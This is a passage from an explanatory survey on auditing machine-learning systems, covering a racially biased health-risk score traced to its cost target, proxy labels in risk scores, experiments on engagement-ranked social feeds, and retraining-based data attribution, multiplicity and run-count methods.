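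Training can improve models' reports of what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues reran questions without the supplied information to see when it had affected the answer, then trained models to end each answer with a correct statement of what they had relied on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the accuracy of one small model's statements rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning left the accuracy of the statements in its final answers at chance. After training on users' suggestions alone, the model became worse at reporting the influence of search tools and other software, with accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. The fully trained version was still wrong in about one case in six, and Zhou and colleagues advise continuing to rerun the model without each piece of information in high-stakes settings to see whether the answer changes.

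## Testing the target a system was built to predict or maximise

Changing a model's inputs shows what it responds to, but a model can respond sensibly to every input and still predict the wrong thing because its developer gave it the wrong target. This happened with a health-risk algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced a racial disparity in the algorithm's scores to its target and tested a repair. Outsiders can rarely do this because they need the scores, the inputs, the target and a record of what later happened to each patient. The researchers had all four through a large teaching hospital.

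### How a health-risk score came to favour white patients

The algorithm selected patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

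Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that black patients were sicker at equal scores. They had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes, by margins that earlier medical research links to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%.

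To estimate how many black patients missed out, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker black patient below it, and repeated this until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

One possible cause was that the algorithm simply predicted badly for black patients, as models often do for groups that are scarce in their training data. In that case it should also have gone wrong on its own target, which was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this with a test of calibration. Among patients with the same score R, the average outcome Y should be the same in both groups:

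E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm therefore predicted costs, the target its developer had set, about equally well for both groups. However, black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill.

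Both results hold because black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 when the comparison held the particular illnesses constant. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and problems between patients and doctors. They cite a trial in which black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a black doctor.

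Better prediction would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a black patient's, and the programme admits everyone whose costs will reach $8,000 that year. Even if the model predicted costs perfectly, the programme would admit white patients with four conditions but black patients only if they had five.

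### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the target. They trained three new models that differed only in the label, the recorded quantity that each model learned to predict. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each model put in the top 3%, in the third of the data kept out of training.

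| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Replacing costs with chronic conditions as the target nearly doubled the black share of the group, raising it by 12.6 percentage points. The standard error of each share is about 0.3 points, so sampling error does not explain the increase.

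The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, about a quarter less. That difference would matter to an insurer that only wanted to find its most expensive members. But care management works mostly by preventing emergencies, and it increases some other spending, such as on primary care. The patients chosen by the two models accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

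Doctors reviewed patients' records before enrolling them, so they could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health 26.9%.

The algorithm produced a racial disparity even though the developer had excluded race from its inputs. The disparity came from the outcome that the algorithm learned to predict, so any set of inputs that predicted costs accurately would have reproduced it. Explanations based on inputs would not have revealed this problem. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, imagine a similar algorithm and an explanation, such as a set of Shapley values, that correctly names last year's medical costs as an important feature. The explanation would not show that low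 costs can mean unmet need instead of good health. Smart and Kasirzadeh conclude that explaining some outputs requires an account of the society that produced the data. The label experiment is more encouraging for developers, because it shows that they can produce a fairer score without first making access to health care equal.

### What the manufacturer and the health systems did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the prediction target from future costs to an index that combined predicted costs and predicted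 health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is better evidence than the hospital experiment alone, because it comes from the developer's own system and about 70 times as many patients.

The paper did not name the product, but the US senator Wyden (2024) identified its developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer told a Senate hearing in February 2024 that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. The fault extended beyond one company. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

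The California Welfare and Institutions Code now requires algorithms that assess members of Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, to account for how ill people are relative to the care they use, and to use more than past costs. The state also built its own algorithm, which puts each member in a low, medium or high risk tier every month. The algorithm also flags people who are not using services they probably need, according to the California Department of Health Care Services' *About RSST*. Low use of health care, which would have lowered a patient's score under the old target, can now lead to an offer of help. No comparable evidence shows whether private health systems have made the same change.

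### Label bias and the checks that miss it

Costs are a biased label, meaning that their relationship to what they stand for differs systematically between groups. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines this bias precisely for labels that are effects of the true outcome, as medical costs are effects of illness. Such a label is unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it is statistically independent of their group. Costs fail this test because equally ill black and white patients have different costs.

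An audit that compares predictions with the recorded label cannot detect this bias. Mhasawade and colleagues show that trying to improve fairness on a biased label can create unfairness on the true outcome. In the invented example above, a model that did not know patients' race would predict similar costs for a black and a white patient with four conditions each. If the developer added race to make the cost predictions accurate for each group, the model would predict $6,400 for the black patient and $8,000 for the white patient, and only the white patient would get into the programme.

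An auditor who can't observe the true outcome may still have a second measure that is free of the bias. If groups with equal scores differ on that measure, the score is also miscalibrated for the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure could hide a real difference. In the health study, the second measures were blood tests and other clinical readings, which differed greatly between groups with equal scores.

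A label can be accurate and still be the wrong target. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) describes how a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained models in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those most at risk. The deaths were recorded correctly, but one model learned that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors knew that asthmatics were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that followed the model would have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care to survive.

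The doctors wanted to know who would die if everybody received the same care. No hospital records that outcome, so checking the labels could not have supplied it. Obermeyer and colleagues' preferred target has a milder form of the same problem. Hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the sickest. The label experiment did not test that assumption. Testing it would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally assigned at random.

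### When an extra input makes predictions worse

A developer who is stuck with a poor target can reduce the harm by leaving some inputs out, though no choice of inputs removes the bias from an accurate prediction of costs. Developers often give a model every feature they have, reasoning that useful information improves the predictions and the model can give the rest no weight. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this reasoning can fail when the target is a proxy.

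Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z an extra one. Without Z, the best prediction of the proxy is E[Y′ | X], its average among people with the same X. With Z, the best prediction is E[Y′ | X, Z]. Let D be the second prediction minus the first, so that it measures how far the extra feature moves a person's score. Adding Z then changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

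E[D²] − 2E[D × Y]

The first term is never negative. The second term reduces the error only if the extra feature tends to raise the scores of people whose true outcome is higher than that of others with the same X. If it tends to lower their scores, both terms make the error larger.

When the model is linear in Z, this leads to a simple rule about signs. A developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round:

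sign of E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = − sign of E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

A feature with no correlation with the true outcome should also stay out if it changes the predictions. The rule misses some harmful features, because a weak correlation in the right direction may be too small to outweigh the first term. But if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds.

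The rule is well suited to criminal risk scores, which are meant to predict offending but which developers train on arrests. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives in a district where 60% of offences lead to an arrest and the other in one where 30% do. Suppose also that people's offending tends to move back towards the average of eight offences, so that a good forecast is halfway between eight and a person's past number of offences.

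| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past offences that this implies | 5 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 6.5 | 9 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed district. That person needed fewer offences to build up the record and will probably commit fewer in future, but still faces more arrests. If the developer adds district to the inputs, the model predicts arrests better, but it also gives the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend. The developer can calculate the correlation between district and arrests from the data, but needs an assumption to estimate the correlation between district and offending, because no one has a full record of offences.

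Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored that assumption with data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had data on future arrests but had to simulate future offences, under a range of assumptions about how location relates to offending. The model without location predicted offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. The model with location did better when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can use this exercise to learn which assumption the decision to include location depends on, but not which assumption is true.

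Their second case used a public, artificial version of the hospital data, which imitates the statistical patterns in the real records, so it did not need simulated outcomes to check the proxy against. It compared two models that predicted future costs. The larger one used all 150 available features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and enrolled more black patients, whatever the number of places in the programme.

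So removing inputs would have helped somewhat in the health case, even with the wrong target. The size of the benefit for the commercial product is unknown, because the larger model used race and the product did not. Where a better label exists, changing the target is a more direct fix. Where that label would be expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small sample and using that sample to decide which inputs to keep.

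### Ranking feeds by engagement

The algorithms that rank social media posts also have a target, usually engagement. They predict how likely a user is to click on, like, share or reply to each post, and put the posts with the highest predicted engagement near the top. Engagement stands in for what users value, much as rewards stand in for good answers when language models are trained. But people may click on things they would rather not have seen.

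In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and about posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer views from the other side. Engagement and stated preference therefore diverge, as costs and illness do. Testing whether this difference affects people's politics requires changing what they see for a while and measuring their political views afterwards.

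#### Switching the algorithm off and on

The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

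The result was soon disputed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm in the experiment was not the usual one. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for those months, but the objection is to generalising from it to Facebook's ordinary ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues raise a different doubt, that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. They tested this on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could recruit American users, assign them at random to one or the other, and pay them to stay on it. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Of the original participants, 76% had been using the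 algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and of switching it on in the second.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
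| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects are in standard deviations. Apart from the last row, every effect of switching on was statistically significant, and no effect of switching off was. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The figures measure the effect of being assigned to a feed. The effect of using it could be slightly larger, because only about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

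Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded what the two feeds contained. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the algorithmic posts and 26.7% of the chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. The share of liberal posts was almost the same in both.

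People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. This could explain the asymmetry, because posts from followed accounts still appear in a user's chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried the algorithm than for those who hadn't. For people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off did not change whom they followed. An earlier experiment is consistent with this explanation. People who stopped using Facebook in 2018, and so lost access to the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, became less polarised.

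The comparison between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off is less reliable than either experiment alone. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than the other participants. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who reject an algorithmic feed may also differ in personality, which the researchers did not measure.

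#### Changing one kind of post

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes the order of posts, the accounts that appear and the balance between news and entertainment at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm and moved only one kind of post. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

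Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Both experiments lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and the changes began after the third day.

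The main outcome was affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party's supporters, which participants reported on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth to the other party, in surveys within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth to the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
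| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Except in the first row, effects are in points out of 100, relative to a control group whose feed the extension did not change. Sadness moved in the same direction as anger. Neither emotion differed significantly between the groups in the final survey, so the effects on both were probably short-lived.

Two points is a small change, and the 95% confidence intervals for the final survey only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues note that American partisans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. This comparison helps to convey the size of the effect but not its duration, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The result is more convincing because the experiments pushed in opposite directions and produced opposite effects.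 In addition, 74% of participants said they had noticed no change on X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation, but this need not contradict the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who removed nine tenths of the hostile posts. Gauthier and colleagues' participants switched between two feeds that both contained plenty of politics, which is a weak test of the effect of hostile posts in particular.

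### What feed experiments cannot isolate

Neither experiment on X shows that ranking by engagement is the cause. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways besides its target. Piccardi and colleagues changed the supply of hostile posts directly, without testing why the algorithm had shown them. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the usual explanation that hostile posts spread because they attract clicks. Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile posts by amplifying politics in general. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Removing hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited, shared or liked, though a larger study might find a small one.

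Only the platform can test the target itself. It would have to train two ranking models on the same data to predict different targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs. One model would predict engagement and the other, say, whether users will later be glad they saw a post. The platform would then use each model to rank posts for a random set of users.

The experiment cannot measure long-run effects either, for different reasons. Seven weeks is long enough for people to follow new accounts, but not to show whether their opinions keep shifting, level off or return to where they started. The asymmetry on X also suggests that years of earlier use had already shaped most participants, so an experiment that begins today cannot measure the effect of an algorithm on someone who had never used one. The platform may also change its algorithm while a study is running, without telling the researchers.

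The most serious omission may be the effect on what people post. An experiment on a few thousand readers doesn't change anyone else's feed, so politicians, journalists and activists reach almost the same audience as before and have no reason to write differently. If a platform pushed hostile posts down for everybody, people who write them to gain attention might moderate their tone or learn to phrase the same hostility in ways the classifier misses. The total effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect measured in individual readers. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, leaving similar communities unchanged, and comparing what people in each write over many months.

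## Retraining a model on altered data

In a retraining test, the investigator alters the training examples but keeps the prediction target the same, trains the model again in the same way and compares the results. Obermeyer and colleagues instead kept the hospital's patients and changed what the model learned to predict about them. For the hiring model that invites too few people from group B, an investigator might delete the ratings given by a manager suspected of unfairness, ask a panel to rate the same employees again, or add records of successful employees from group B.

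The comparison needs a control. Adding 500 records from group B also makes the dataset larger, which might improve the results no matter which group the records came from, so the investigator should train another version with 500 extra records from group A. To control for a deletion, the investigator should train a version with the same number of records deleted at random.

### The influence of a single example

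The smallest possible alteration is to leave out one example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the leave-one-out influence of training example i on a test case z as

P(correct on z, training on all the data) − P(correct on z, training on all the data except i)

A record's influence is measured with probabilities because training involves chance. If models trained with a record classify an applicant correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 60% of the time, the record's influence on that applicant's classification is 0.30.

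For a dataset of 50,000 examples, directly measuring each example's influence to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about five million training runs.

Duplicates cause a worse problem that more computing can't solve. Suppose a model scores 0.50 without two identical records and 0.70 with either or both of them. Removing just one from the full dataset doesn't change the score, so each has a leave-one-out influence of 0, but removing both lowers the score by 0.20. An investigator who tested the records one at a time would dismiss both. The same thing happens whenever several examples give the model the same information, even if they are not exact copies. In a small illustration in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), only three of the training points had a nonzero leave-one-out value.

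*Data Shapley* (2019) instead divides the credit among training examples with the Shapley value, the same rule that SHAP applies to features. Whichever of the two records is added first contributes 0.20, and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each record receives 0.10, for a total of 0.20. Deleting only one of them would still change nothing, so a record's value does not measure the effect of deleting it alone.

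*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that sharing credit equally also rewards copying. Suppose one of the two records is the original and the other belongs to a data broker who copied it. Each is worth 0.10. If the broker adds a second copy, the three records are worth 0.067 each, and the broker's share rises to 0.133. The Banzhaf value, which averages an example's contribution over every possible set of the other examples, removes this incentive. The broker's single copy is worth 0.10, and two copies are worth 0.05 each, so the broker's total stays the same. But the values no longer add up to the whole effect, since three records at 0.05 total 0.15 rather than 0.20.

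### Training on thousands of random subsets

Feldman and Zhang used the same set of models to estimate the influence of every example, which avoids separate runs for each one. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the models are therefore trained on any given example, and the difference in accuracy between them and the other 30% estimates that example's influence. They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection.

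This measures a record's average influence over many subsets of the dataset, which makes duplicates easier to detect. In the example above, a record's duplicate is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so the record's estimated influence is 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06, instead of 0.

They used the method to study memorisation, which they define as an example's influence on itself. A model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them all reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, even though some were mislabelled or bizarre. Deleting the same number of examples at random reduced it by 2.6 points.

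Much of a realistic dataset consists of rare cases. If the data contains one photograph of an unusual type of boat, the model can learn about that type only from that photograph, and nothing in the statistics distinguishes it from a labelling mistake. A model that did not memorise mistakes would therefore fail to learn the rare cases too. Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 ImageNet test images for which exactly one memorised training example had a large influence, and the two images usually looked alike. In hiring, the record of the only past employee who came from the army might determine how the model treats the next applicant from the army, and a careless rating of that employee would then do lasting harm.

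Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used random subsets to predict the result of training on data that nobody had yet tried. For each test image, they fitted a linear rule:

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if training example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and the weight θᵢ is the example's estimated effect on the output. The output is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the image. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, since most training images should not affect the output for a given test image.

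Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each of these networks took 17 seconds to train, and one machine with eight chips could train 40,000 a day. They trained about four million networks in all.

The linear rules' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average output of networks trained on new random halves of the data. The rules also predicted the effect of deleting hand-picked groups of images, with a correlation of 0.96, although the researchers had fitted them only to random subsets. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues then used the rules to look for a small group of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify the test image. Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was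 enough for a fifth. Retraining without the group produced the predicted mistake in more than 90% of cases. Relabelling required changing fewer images than deletion did, and 35 wrong labels were enough to cause a mistake on half of the test images.

*DsDm* (2024), which applies datamodels to choosing training text for language models, notes that a linear rule gives each example a fixed effect whatever else is in the data. This is a limitation when the data contain duplicates. Fitted to random halves of the data, the rule would give each of the two identical records a weight of 0.10.

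| Records in the training data | Actual score | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The rule correctly predicts that deleting both records causes a drop of 0.20, but wrongly predicts that deleting one causes a drop of 0.10. A datamodel is therefore best used to choose which deletions to test by retraining, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

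### Same data, different decisions

Two training runs usually differ in their starting weights and in the order of the examples, even when the data is the same. The software generates both at random from a number called the seed.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models can still behave very differently in use, and the usual accuracy check can't show which will work well because they all pass it. The paper reports this problem in several kinds of systems, including medical imaging, language and health records, where models that differed only in their random seed performed differently on tests designed to resemble real conditions.

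Model multiplicity is the existence of many such equally good models. When they give different answers about the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity, the subject of *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured it for medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. Yet at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on 1.2% of blood-cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasound scans with another.

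Those percentages count a scan even if 49 models agree and one does not, so they can only grow as researchers train more models. A measure without this defect is self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same procedure agree about a person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate it from B models, of which B₁ predict yes and B₀ predict no:

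self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Researchers trained 101 random forests to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the models split about 83 to 18 or more evenly on their predictions. For nearly a quarter, it was around 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model one happened to pick. An ordinary audit would have missed this, because the average differences in error rates between racial groups were small.

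Cooper and colleagues gave each model a different random sample of the training data, so their figures include the effect of the sample as well as the seed. This is arguably the fairer test, since the developer's dataset is only one of many it could have collected. In a simulation in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points made similar predictions even where the two classes overlapped. When each tree was trained on a fresh sample, their predictions conflicted far more often in that region.

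Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks, varying one source of chance at a time. Varying the starting weights often caused more disagreement about individual cases than varying the order of the training examples. An investigator who varies only the order may therefore overestimate a model's stability.

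### How many runs a fair comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs of each version needed to tell a real effect from the variation between runs:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs on identical data, and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. This many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level. If the hiring model's impact ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a change of 0.10 takes four runs of each version, a change of 0.05 takes 16, and a change of 0.02 takes 100. With only a handful of runs, σ is uncertain, so a few extra runs are wise.

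One run on each version of the data can show that the change had an effect only if the two results differ by more than about 2.77σ, or 0.14 for the hiring model. A rise from 0.6 to 0.75 would be large enough, but a rise to 0.7 would not.

The number of runs needed varies between experiments. For speech-recognition models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculates that detecting the same difference in one measure of disparity takes five runs per version for ethnic groups in one dataset and 94 for accents in another. Both figures are based on a spread estimated from six runs, and the paper treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. In a 72-run experiment described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), replacing half of a model's web text with synthetic text raised its scores by about five points. This gain was 14 to 26 times the standard deviation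 between runs, so one run of each version would have been enough to detect it.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs, because they cover only the choice of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice as large as the variation from the choice of questions. Holding one source of chance fixed doesn't help much either. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss (prediction error) of small language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

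Sometimes the average matters less than the risk of a bad result. A hospital that retrains its model every year may want to know how often the retrained model falls below a safety standard. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) shows that 22 runs without a failure are needed to establish, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10%.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing data

Even with enough runs, the answer depends on how the investigator alters the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three alterations. If f is the behaviour being studied and θ is the trained model, removing a document z changes the behaviour by f(θ trained without z) − f(θ). The effect of reweighting z is a slope, the rate at which f changes as z starts to count slightly more in training. Replacing a mixture w of sources with another mixture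 w′ changes the behaviour by f(θ trained on w′) − f(θ trained on w).

Suppose a language model answers 70% of French questions correctly when 10% of its training text is French, 70.5% when the share is 11%, and 40% when there is no French at all. Near the present mixture, each extra percentage point of French raises accuracy by half a point. Extending that slope down to zero predicts 65% accuracy without French, which is 25 points too high. Deleting a single French document out of millions would have no measurable effect. If the developer doubles the French text and removes computer code to keep the total the same, the model may get better at French and worse at programming, and the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes.

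The results also depend on whether whole documents or smaller pieces of text are targeted. Matlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible for a model's toxic language reduced the toxicity by at most 10%, whereas penalising small clusters of toxic words during training reduced it at least fourfold. They add that the documents that taught a model something are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, because it may already have learned all it can from them.

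### The cost of retraining a language model

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 4.4 million hours, so 10,000 such chips would take about 18 days. Testing a single alteration with four training runs on the original data and four on the altered data would take those 10,000 chips almost five months.

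Researchers with smaller budgets do fewer training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a study of models trained on filtered text, ran its main designs three times at seven billion parameters and one of the filtered versions only once. With three runs of each version, researchers can reliably detect only effects larger than about 2.3 standard deviations, according to the formula above. Testing every document by retraining is infeasible at any model size, so researchers first choose which documents to test using influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining.

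If the suspect data is instead a post-training set of 10,000 example answers of 500 tokens each, one pass over it with the same 70-billion-parameter model takes three million times less arithmetic than pretraining, or about an hour and a half on one such chip. In practice, the model would need several chips to fit in memory. An investigator who has the weights from before post-training can therefore repeat this stage dozens of times.

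### Small models as stand-ins

To study pretraining data, researchers usually alter the data of a small model and assume that a large one would respond in the same way. This works fairly well. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of text. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell across the selections with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computing to train. The agreement held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. It was weaker on two tests of factual question answering for the smallest models, which took 1/370 as much computing to train as the largest.

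Small models can also help to identify influential examples. In an experiment on ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the weights of a datamodel from a network 1,000 times smaller than the one they wanted to explain. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. Both figures are low, partly because the estimation methods are crude and training is random.

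*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of using small models to choose between datasets for larger ones. The researchers trained 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes and three random seeds, using about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. They then checked how often the better of two collections for a small model was also better at one billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the computing of the larger models, predicted the better collection for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Extrapolating a curve fitted to several model sizes was no more accurate.

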